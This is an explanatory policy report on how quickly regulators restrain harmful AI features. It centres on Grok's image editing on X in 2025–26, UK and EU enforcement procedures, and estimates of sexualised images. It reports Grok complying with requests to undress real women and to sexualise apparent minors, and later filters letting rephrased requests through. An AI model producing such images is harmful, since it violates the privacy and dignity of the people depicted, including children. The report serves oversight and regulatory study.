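# How fast regulators act when a new AI feature causes harm

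## How harm spreads after a launch and how enforcement proceeds

A generative AI feature makes new text, pictures or video on request, such as a chatbot inside a messaging app or an image editor inside a social network. A company can switch one on for all its users in a day. If the feature causes harm, the company can change or withdraw it, or a public authority with the right legal power can order a change. Such authorities include online safety regulators, data protection authorities, competition authorities and, for vehicles, licensing bodies. Their investigations usually take months. The time from launch to the *first restraint* is shorter and often matters more to the people harmed. The first restraint is the first change that limited the harmful feature, whether the company made it or an authority ordered it.

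A feature added to an existing platform can spread quickly because the users are already there and see the new button the next time they open the app. With a new product, people must first hear of it, install it and open an account, and in the weeks this takes a regulator may learn of a problem while few people have met it. AI features also make each use quick and easy to repeat. A user can fake a photograph of a neighbour in seconds by typing a sentence, a task that once took skill and an evening, and can do it a hundred times. Where the outputs appear in public, other users see what the feature can do and copy the request, and the platform's recommendation system may pass the results on to strangers. The image editing of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, spread in this way for eleven days in the episode of 2025–26.

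### The steps of an enforcement case

Procedures differ between countries, but most cases go through roughly the same nine steps, and the UK and the EU are good examples. The UK regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act (OSA), a 2023 law that places safety duties on online services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, against the largest platforms.

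Enforcement starts with *detection*, when an authority learns that something is wrong. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) lists the usual routes, including user complaints, whistleblowers, press reports and the company's own admission. One harmful post will rarely be enough, because the OSA concerns a service's safety systems rather than single items of content. *First contact* with the company then helps the authority judge whether the case merits an investigation. Ofcom may invite the company to comment, or skip this step to open a case sooner if there is a risk of serious harm. It can also send a warning letter or accept assurances that the company will fix the problem. If the company agrees to restrict the feature at this stage, the first restraint comes before any investigation opens.

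The *decision on jurisdiction* settles which authority may act and under which law. It prevents contradictory orders but can delay action. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, a policy paper that proposes turning an existing EU agency into a digital enforcer, Zenner and Koomen (2026) counted 315 EU-level bodies with a role in the digital rules. Their example is TikTok's recommender system, which falls under four EU laws, each with its own supervisors and timetable. The DSA removes part of the problem because national regulators lose their DSA powers over a matter once the Commission opens proceedings on it against a very large platform (Council of the EU, 2022).

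*Evidence requests* come next, because the company holds most of the facts, such as the number of images, which filters were used and what the staff knew. The researcher Matteo Fabbri told Tech Policy Press that Commission investigations usually begin with these requests. The Commission may send them before it formally opens proceedings, and it can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for a misleading answer.

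The authority's *provisional findings* set out the case that the company has to answer. Section 130 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue a provisional notice once it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that a provider has failed in a duty. The steps that Ofcom proposes in the notice become compulsory only with the final decision. *The company's reply* guards against mistakes but takes time. Ofcom typically allows at least 20 working days for a written reply and aims to hold an oral hearing 10 to 20 working days after that, so this stage ordinarily takes six to eight weeks. Ofcom can move faster where a continuing failure is doing significant harm. The DSA gives the company at least 14 days to reply.

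The authority rules on the breach in the *final decision*, where it can order changes and impose a fine. At Ofcom, a senior official who took no part in the investigation makes this decision, which helps guard against investigators' bias towards their own theory. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; the maximum under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover. *Compliance monitoring* then checks that the company carries out the order, and under both regimes the authority can add daily penalties for delay.

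An *appeal* lets an independent court correct the authority, and it can take longer than all the earlier stages. Zenner and Koomen cite the Google Shopping competition case, in which Google lost its last appeal more than seven years after the Commission ruled against it. They say the conduct continued throughout.

### The arithmetic of delay

The harm that a late restraint allows has a simple form:

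H = r × T + L

Here r is the harm per day, T is the number of days from launch to first restraint, and L is the harm from whatever remains online afterwards. The length of the inquiry affects the result only if nobody restrains the feature until the final decision.

In a hypothetical case, a social network adds a photo editor, and users make 20,000 abusive images a day with it. The company switches the function off after 8 days, by which time users have made 160,000 images. The regulator finishes its inquiry after nine months, or about 270 days. Switching the function off a week sooner, after one day, would have reduced the total to 20,000, or 87.5% fewer images, while finishing the inquiry a week sooner would not have changed it. If the function had instead run until the final decision, finishing the inquiry a week sooner would have cut the total from 5.4 million images to 5.26 million,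 a reduction of less than 3%.

A shorter T also reduces L, because the material that stays online dates from before the restraint. If half of the images survive as copies, an eight-day delay leaves 80,000 in circulation and a one-day delay leaves 10,000. A later clean-up can reduce L but not the first term.

The example simplifies in at least two ways. First, the daily rate is seldom constant while a feature is spreading. If users made 1,000 images on the first day and the number doubled each day, they would reach 255,000 after eight days, half of them on the eighth. Second, first restraints tend to be incomplete. If the company's fix stopped only 80% of the abuse, users would go on making 4,000 images a day for the remaining 262 days of the inquiry, more than a million in all and several times what they had made before the fix. The length of an inquiry therefore matters when the first restraint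 is weak, which gives an authority a reason to check a company's fix before treating the case as less urgent.

### When the harm falls, and whether anyone can undo it

How much harm a quick restraint prevents depends on when the harm occurs. Social media posts are a well-measured example of harm that peaks early. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied removals on Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In ordinary periods, half of the posts that Facebook removed were last visible within 21 hours of publication. The removals prevented only about 21% of the engagement the posts would have drawn, because most of the potential audience had already seen them. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, found a similar figure, 24–30%, for news providers'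 posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Edelson concluded in an interview with Northeastern Global News (2025) that moderation has to work as fast as the algorithm that recommends the posts.

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated how illegal posts spread across a network of about 10,000 accounts, using the removal delays that five platforms had reported to an EU database for 2024. Removal cut the spread by 95–100% when it took less than nine hours on average. At one day, it cut the number of views and the number of people reached by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made practically no difference. They estimate that actual delays averaged 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Most platforms report that they act within about a day of a notification, so a large part of the delay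 probably comes before anyone has flagged the post, which corresponds to the detection stage of an enforcement case.

The exact hours should not carry much weight, because the simulation treats illegal posts as no more attractive than legal ones and leaves out recommendations from beyond a user's own network. All of these studies are also about individual posts rather than features. A post soon reaches its whole audience, but a feature keeps producing new posts, so an authority that stops it on day 46 still prevents the posts it would have produced from day 47 onwards, even if the first day's images can no longer be recalled.

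Other harm builds slowly. *Commission steps up DSA enforcement on child safety and platform design*, from the civil-society project CADE, describes Commission action over design features that may encourage prolonged use. One evening of scrolling does a child little damage. Any damage accumulates over months, as does the evidence for it, so an authority loses much less by investigating such a feature carefully for a few weeks before it acts.

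How quickly harm spreads doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A company can refund an unfair charge even if it reached a million customers on the first day, but nobody can retrieve a fake nude picture of a real woman once strangers have saved it, or undo an injury from a car. Slow harm can also be permanent, since a rival that loses its customers over a year may close for good. The case for restraining a feature quickly is clearest when the harm is both early and irreversible. But a restraint can also do irreversible harm, for instance to a small company that runs out of money while its only product is switched off.

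### Restraint before the final decision

An *interim measure* is a binding order that restrains conduct while an investigation is still open. According to Recital 142 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), part of the law's explanatory preamble, the purpose is to avoid developments that a final decision could hardly reverse. The authority needs to show only a *prima facie breach*, one that appears to exist at first sight, which is a lower standard than a final decision requires.

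Article 70 of the DSA, in the text from the Council of the EU, requires both a prima facie breach and urgency due to a risk of serious damage to users of the service before the Commission can order interim measures. The order must have a time limit, but the Commission may renew it. The test for interim measures is stricter under EU competition law, where the damage to competition must be serious and irreparable.

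Competition authorities have had such powers the longest and have used them sparingly. The European Commission's *Legal framework for and the use of interim measures* (2024), a report on the national competition authorities of the 27 member states, counted 95 interim decisions between May 2004 and June 2024. That is about five a year for the whole Union, and France, Belgium and Italy account for 52 of them. Interim measures can also take months. The Belgian authority holds a hearing within a month and decides within another month, while the French authority has an indicative period of 90 days before the hearing. Those times are short for a competition case, but the photo editor in the example caused its harm in eight days.

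Much of the time goes to *due process*, the safeguards owed to a party before or soon after a decision against it: notice, access to the evidence, a hearing, reasons for the decision and review by a court. These safeguards also protect users, because an authority that acts in the first week has less evidence than it will have later and may shut down a harmless feature that millions of people use.

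Still, legislators have trimmed these safeguards for interim measures. The European Commission found that 16 national competition authorities have special procedures for such measures, most of which limit the rights of defence in some way. In cases of extreme urgency, the Italian authority can issue an order without hearing the company, but it must let the company respond before confirming the order. The Portuguese authority can postpone both the hearing and access to the file until after the order. The DSA is less explicit. Article 79 guarantees a hearing before a final decision or a fine and does not mention interim measures, but it requires the Commission to respect the rights of defence throughout the proceedings.

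### Duties before launch

Everything described so far happens after launch, whereas a duty that applies before launch aims to prevent the harm, or at least to lower its daily rate from the first day. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to dignity, private life and the rights of the child. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

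The platform carries out this assessment itself and does not need the Commission's approval to launch. A feature can therefore launch after a careless or optimistic assessment, and the authority may learn of a problem at the same time as the public. The duty can still speed up enforcement, because a skipped assessment is easier to prove than harm, which requires outputs, victims and some account of the cause. Investigators need only ask for the document and check its date, and a missing document could in principle support a prima facie finding within days. A poor assessment is much harder to deal with, because the dispute is then about what a competent company would have foreseen.

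Similarly, in the UK, if a company skipped its risk assessment or did it badly, Ofcom can order it to reduce a serious risk that the company never identified. But Ofcom gives that order in its final decision, after the provisional notice and the company's reply.

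## Grok image editing on X: eleven days of spread

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and also owns X. When a user tags Grok's account in a reply on X, Grok answers in the same public thread. Since at least May 2025, some users had been asking it to undress women in photographs. In late December 2025, X made it much easier to edit other people's pictures, and within about two weeks Grok had posted millions of sexualised images.

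### From the edit button to the surge

X added an "Edit image" button to posted pictures. A user clicked it, typed a change and received the altered picture in seconds. The button was on by default, people who posted pictures could not opt out, and X did not tell them when someone edited one. Users were already complaining about the feature on 24 December, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Musk promoted it on 25 December with a video in which a user adds two children to a photograph of a couple. By the next day it was available on the web version as well as the app, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025).

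*Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, dates the feature's launch to 29 December. The eleven days run from that date to 8 January. If the count starts on 24 December instead, X took about 16 days to restrict the feature.

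The earlier days add few images, because the surge began a week after the button appeared. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) obtained counts of Grok's public posts from the analytics company Tweet Binder for their New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December and more than 4.4 million in the following nine, a fourteenfold increase. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and output then rose to nearly 600,000 images a day. A regulator watching only the volume of images in the first week would have seen little reason to hurry.

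Making requests in public replies helped them spread. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image, and "her", "remove" and "bikini" were among the common words in those requests. A stranger could type a few words under a woman's photograph, and Grok would post the altered version publicly beneath it. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and other users who then asked for sexualised versions in the comments.

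Before Grok, someone who wanted a fake picture of a real person naked or nearly naked had to find a *nudification tool*, an AI system that alters photos in this way. They then had to upload a photo, make the fake in private and post it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok reduced these four steps to one, since making the picture also published it.

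On 28 December, Grok produced a sexualised image of two girls who looked 12 to 16 years old, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026). The chatbot's widely quoted apology for that image was a reply to a user's prompt, and xAI itself had made no statement. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had also posted that "lapses in safeguards" were being fixed. But Grok was still fulfilling requests for sexualised images on 6 January, according to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026). On the same day, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Slow detection therefore did not delay the first restraint, since AI Forensics had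 published Bouchaud's figures on 5 January and Ofcom contacted X that day.

### The two restrictions

X and xAI first restricted Grok's image tools on about 9 January. (Conger and colleagues give 8 January, and time zones may explain the difference.) Grok began telling users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" (Nolan, 2026). The companies made this change themselves, under pressure from several governments but before any country had blocked Grok.

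The restriction limited who could use the feature, but Grok could still draw the same things. Paying users could still undress people in images, according to Futurism's running timeline. Non-paying users could still reach the editor through the "Edit image" button, and the standalone Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

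In the second change, on 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied worldwide, including to paying users. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X promised to stop Grok from generating new images of this kind only in places where they are illegal. By this time Ofcom had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

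The second restriction also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block did not extend to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that users could still obtain full nudity and sexual acts there. It also reports apparent minors in images made with Grok's image generator as late as 19 January.

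X introduced both changes within days of deciding to, which suggests that at least simple versions were feasible before launch. On 11 June, five months after the first restriction, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about the harm to privacy.

### How many images Grok made

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. In the sample, 12,995 images met this definition and 101 of the sexualised images appeared to show children, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then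 scaled these up to the total:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of apparent children

Because the sample is large, chance error in the first figure is small, about 30,000 either way. The 95% range for the second is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. CCDH used AI to help classify the images, although a spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was also "manually reviewed". If the classification was off by five percentage points, the total would change by about 230,000.

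Conger and colleagues studied a larger set of images but asked only what share were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified pictures containing women, the other judged whether a picture was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41% or more, an estimate they call conservative. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

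Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images, which Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, is mostly from before the surge. Google's Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but this includes ordinary pictures of children and some 18-year-old adults. Bouchaud checked that subset by hand and found 30 images of young girls or women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Bouchaud did not estimate a total from the sample and warns against generalising beyond it.

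Faster estimates were available to regulators and journalists at the time, but they differed more than a hundredfold. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it observed. That is 1,440 a day, far fewer than later counts imply. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that a few days later the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour over 24 hours, or 160,000 a day. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. If that share comes from the same day, Oh saw about 190,000 images, compared with a daily average of 490,000 in the Tweet Binder data, so Oh's collection was probably incomplete.

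### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap between CCDH's estimate of 3.0 million sexualised images and the New York Times' 1.8 million comes from differences in what they counted. CCDH's two extra days account for only about 0.14 million. Applying CCDH's 65% rate of sexualised images to the newspaper's 4.4 million images gives 2.86 million, about 1.06 million more than the newspaper's estimate. CCDH included men, who would account for about half of that difference if women made up 81% of its sexualised images, as in Bouchaud's sample. The newspaper's stricter threshold would account for the other half. This division is rough because the 81% comes from a different week, but it suggests that the two estimates are compatible.

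Bouchaud's 53% is lower than CCDH's 65%. Both counted swimwear, but CCDH also counted sexual poses and fluids, and its sample covers the surge, when more users were probably copying the bikini requests. Bouchaud found apparent minors in minimal attire in 0.15% of images, while CCDH put sexualised images of children at 0.5%. Age is hard to judge from a generated picture, so both figures are approximate.

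More importantly, these counts are based on the finished pictures, so they don't show what the user typed, whether the person pictured was real, or whether that person agreed. A woman who asked Grok to improve her own beach photograph could be in the total. CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without consent, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Most probably were, given how often users tagged Grok under other people's posts, but Bouchaud's 97.5% figure for this covers every kind of request, including requests to check facts. The counts also leave out images that users made privately in the Grok app or on its website.

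### How many existed on a given day

CCDH's figure of 3.0 million sexualised images over eleven days averages about 273,000 a day, but the rate was uneven. Subtracting the New York Times' count of 4.4 million images from CCDH's total of 4.62 million leaves about 0.22 million for 29 and 30 December together. If 65% of the images were sexualised throughout, Grok produced roughly 70,000 sexualised images a day before Musk's post and 320,000 a day after it, with a peak of perhaps 390,000.

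Neither organisation published a full day-by-day table, but the peak of about 600,000 images a day limits how many can have been made in any part of the nine days. At most 2.4 million of the 4.4 million images can date from 5 to 8 January, so at least 2.0 million were made in the five days before. At the peak rate, those five days can account for at most 3.0 million. Adding the images from the first two days and taking 65% of the total gives the range in the first row below.

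| By the start of | Sexualised images if the rate was even | Sexualised images using the daily counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January, when Ofcom first contacted X | 1.9 million | about 1.7 million (range 1.4–2.1 million) |
| 9 January, after X limited Grok to paying users | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 12 January, when Ofcom opened its investigation | 3.8 million at most | 3.0–4.0 million |

The last row is uncertain because both counts end on 8 January. The lower figure is the total if the output of sexualised images stopped on 9 January, and the upper figure is the total if it continued at the surge's average rate. Conger and colleagues say that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, so the true figure is probably nearer 3.0 million. Either way, at least three-quarters of the images that existed when the formal investigation opened were made before X's first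 restriction.

The same method shows that users had made at most about 0.9 million of the 3.0 million sexualised images before 2 January. The warnings about images of children were public by that day. If X had switched the feature off completely then, a week before its first restriction, it would have prevented at least two-thirds of the images.

### Images made after the restrictions

AI Forensics made the most direct before-and-after comparison. In its first sample, about half of the images Grok made on X showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. X announced its block on undressing real people only on 14 January, and limiting the feature to paying users would mainly reduce the number of images, not the proportion that are sexualised. X had therefore probably begun filtering requests before it announced the block, although paying users may also have asked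 for different kinds of images.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a mid-January analysis that found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of users' Grok content. Both results can be right if the second reflects Grok's app and website, where the filters were weaker.

Fontana and colleagues examined how well the block on X was working later. After X refused their request for data under the DSA's research access provisions, they used ten accounts to collect recent conversations from Grok's public replies page at random times each day between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Of the just over 2 million conversations they collected, 51,477 (2.5%) include an image made by Grok. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts that tagged Grok had asked for an image. One figure counts images and the other counts requests, but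 the difference is large enough to suggest that image-making on X had fallen a great deal.

The researchers could retrieve the images for 50,041 of these conversations. They used Qwen3.5, an AI model that reads text and pictures, to find conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. The daily share was usually in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%, so the abuse was continuous rather than a single burst.

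The 65% and 3% figures are not comparable, because CCDH counted any image that looked sexualised, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, a real person and a human check. They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell. Their wording test is only a proxy for consent, and a single reviewer made the final judgements. Users or X may also have deleted the worst images. If all 1,436 missing images were abusive, the share would be nearly 6%.

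Still, the result shows that the block was letting some requests through more than a month after X announced it. About 60% of the confirmed cases involved a request for more revealing clothing and 54% a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, while only 5% involved swimwear. (One conversation can fall into several categories.) The study includes only requests that succeeded, so we would expect this pattern if the filter stopped most requests for bikinis but missed other ways of asking for much the same picture.

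Repeat requesters were responsible for much of the remaining abuse. They made up 170 of the 839 users but accounted for 56% of the 1,526 cases. Suspending every user after their first confirmed case would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, without removing the feature for anyone else. Suspension would have been far less effective during the surge if, as seems likely, many more people were trying the feature once or twice.

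### What stayed online

Restricting the feature did not remove existing images, the quantity L in the formula for total harm. Bouchaud found that most of the content from the first week was still on X on 2 January. CCDH rechecked its sample of 101 sexualised images of apparent children on 15 January, a day after the second restriction, and found 29 still in public posts. Scaled up, this is nearly 7,000 images, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image could still be reachable through its direct web address.

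Images of adults probably stayed online more often. X says it prioritises removing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may fall outside both categories. Even at the same 29% rate, about 860,000 of the 3.0 million sexualised images would still have been online in mid-January.

Reporting an image to X may not have helped victims much. In a 2024 test cited by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues reported images through X's channel for non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks, though it quickly removed images they reported as copyright violations. In June 2026, five months after the restrictions, sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still available on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

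## The UK response to Grok under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, a week after the date CCDH gives for the edit button's launch and four days before X first restricted Grok. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By early December, eleven months after first contacting X, Ofcom had not announced even a provisional finding, and no UK authority had ordered X to change Grok.

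### First contact and a narrower case

Ofcom (2026) gave X until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK, a demand X could have met without changing Grok. X replied by the deadline and, around the same time, limited Grok's image tools to paying users. Ofcom's deadline may have contributed to that decision, but it is hard to say how much because several other governments were pressing X in the same week.

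Ofcom opened its investigation on Monday 12 January, one working day after the deadline. It wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, including before making a significant change to its service, and whether X had taken appropriate steps to keep users from seeing such content and to remove it quickly. It also looked at X's duties to protect children from pornography. When X announced its second restriction on 14 January, Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the case open. The following week, after the surge had ended, Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests that could help establish what had gone wrong.

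The question about the risk assessment looks like the quickest to settle, although Ofcom does not routinely hold these documents. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public dated 4 February, explains that a company must submit its assessment only if Ofcom formally asks for it. Ofcom would not say whether X had submitted one, because the law protects information Ofcom obtains about particular businesses, but it confirmed that it had not penalised X over the assessment. If X had done no assessment, Ofcom could probably have found out within weeks. The lack of a provisional notice many months later suggests either that X had a document and the argument is about its quality, or that Ofcom prefers to bring all its allegations together.

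On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), investigators had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age gate. The fault was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the child protection duties, without making a finding on them, to focus on illegal content. A company that accepts a criticism can evidently act on it at once without an order or finding, so the formal procedure matters most when the company disagrees.

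Ofcom said in the same update that it was still gathering evidence. It promised more news before the end of the year and had published none by early December.

### The route to a final decision

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, its next step is to issue a provisional notice. X could then reply in writing and at a hearing, which would take six to eight weeks at Ofcom's usual pace. Even if Ofcom issued the notice in mid-December, it would be unlikely to reach a final decision before February 2027, 13 months after it opened the investigation.

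The government had hoped for faster action. On 9 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for an update on Ofcom's next steps in "days not weeks", and Ofcom met that request by opening its investigation three days later. Ofcom could not have reached a binding decision that quickly under the ordinary procedure. In *Internet: Safety*, a written answer to Parliament, another minister, Narayan (2026), promised Ofcom the government's "full backing in using all available powers", but political backing does not shorten any of the steps.

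In its statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that a fair process is essential to ensure that final decisions "stick". Fairness matters because a company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which reviews whether Ofcom acted lawfully. If Ofcom had withheld important evidence from X or refused to hear its reply, the tribunal could set the decision aside for that reason, even if X had broken its duties. Ofcom might then have to repeat much of the work, so saving a month on X's reply could delay the final outcome by a year.

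In October, Meta, X and TikTok asked a London court to strike down Ofcom's "extremely onerous" demands for data on their content moderation, according to Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator's head of legal was facing 50 lawyers from the three companies that week, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said Ofcom should not take foolish risks in important legal cases. He also acknowledged that many people see Ofcom as slow and legalistic, and put this down partly to poor communication.

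Fairness is a good reason to hear X before a final decision, but it only partly explains the delay so far. X gets the right to reply in full only when Ofcom issues a provisional notice, which it had not done in the first nine months. Ofcom spent that time collecting and analysing evidence. Cheshire told the MPs that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until it investigated. Anyone could see the pictures in Grok's public replies, but the Act regulates the safety systems behind them, which the public could not see.

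Some of the people who shaped the Act think Ofcom is too cautious. Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the government published its original plans for the law, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). In the same session, the former MP Damian Collins criticised Ofcom's view that platforms have no general duty to look for illegal content proactively, pointing out that the Act requires them to prevent users from encountering it.

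This disagreement affects speed as well as scope. If X had to look for illegal images, the presence of so many in public posts would be strong evidence of a breach. On a narrower reading of the Act, Ofcom needs to know much more about what X did when it learned of them. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work influenced the Act, told the committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act explicitly mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. A regulator that expects to defend every decision in court has a reason to stay close to the Act's wording.

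### Business disruption measures

Ofcom also has a potentially faster route through the courts. It can apply for a *business disruption measure*, a court order that makes other companies cut off a service. One type requires payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from the service. Another requires internet providers to block access to it in the UK, and is meant for cases where cutting off the service's income would not prevent significant harm. In either case, a judge decides whether the order is appropriate and proportionate.

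To get a full order, Ofcom must show that the provider has failed in a duty and that the failure is continuing. It can sometimes apply to the court before making a final decision. For example, Ofcom warned the provider of a suicide forum that it was prepared to go to court soon after the deadline for replying to its provisional decision.

Ofcom can seek an interim order earlier if it can show that the provider is *likely* to be failing in a duty, and that the risk and severity of the harm make it inappropriate to wait for the end of the investigation. This test is easier on paper, but Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety group, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee dated 6 October, that showing a likely failure takes a similar level of evidence to a full order.

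If Ofcom had gone to court on 6 January with a thousand sexualised pictures from Grok's public replies, it could have shown serious harm. To show that X was probably failing in its duties, Ofcom would also have needed to say what precautions X was taking and why they fell short of what was proportionate. It gets those facts from the company, usually through information requests. A lower standard of proof lets the judge be less certain about them, but Ofcom still has to collect them.

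The timing also made an emergency application difficult. The case for urgency was strongest in the first week of January, when Ofcom had no explanation from X. By 15 January Ofcom had X's reply, but X had announced two restrictions, which made it harder to argue that the failure was still serious enough to need emergency action. Ofcom may never have had enough evidence and a strong enough case for urgency at the same time. Later research showed that X's filters let some requests through, but this was a weaker basis for an emergency application than the surge.

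Even a successful application would not have let Ofcom directly make X switch off the feature, because these orders bind payment firms, advertisers and internet providers. Ofcom could have threatened X's income in the hope that X would remove the feature, or asked the court to block all of X in the UK. Ofcom says that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it is unlikely to apply for it routinely.

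### Images made in a private chat

Ofcom's investigation covers X but not the standalone Grok app and website. The Act mainly regulates *user-to-user services*, where people can share content with each other, and search services. It also requires services that publish pornography to check users' ages. X's duties on illegal content applied to pictures that Grok posted in public replies, because other users could see them, but not to pictures that someone made alone in the Grok app.

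*Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) traces the gap to two definitions. Under section 55, the duties on user-to-user services cover content that another user may encounter through the service, and under section 57, the duties on search services cover content that people may encounter in search results. A picture that a model generates for one person in a private chat fits neither definition, even if the app can search the web, because the picture does not come from the search.

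If the picture is pornographic, the provider must use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. The Act could therefore require xAI to check that someone making a fake nude of a colleague was an adult, but not to stop the adult from making it. The same limit had applied to an AI nudification site that Ofcom had fined by January 2026 for lacking robust age checks. In February Ofcom said it was considering investigating xAI over age checks, but could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service.

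If the user later posted the picture on X, X's duties would apply to the post, but the user might instead send it to a school group chat or keep it to threaten the person shown. The exclusion was particularly unfortunate here because, as AI Forensics found, Grok's app and website had weaker filters than its account on X.

Ofcom and the government already had reason to know about the gap. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) set out which chatbots the law does not cover, and said that any change was up to the government and Parliament. It was published on 18 December, eleven days before the date CCDH gives for the edit button's launch.

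The government announced on 16 February that it would bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). To avoid waiting for a new online safety bill, it added a clause to a crime bill already before Parliament. According to the law firm CMS, the clause would let ministers amend the Act through secondary legislation (regulations made under an existing law). Parliament granted this power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

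On 8 December, the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the new rules could cover image, video and audio generators, as well as AI tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of their service producing illegal content, and would face the same maximum fines as other services. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are consulting only on how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and the regulations will follow later that year, so the gap will have stayed open for at least a year after the Grok surge.

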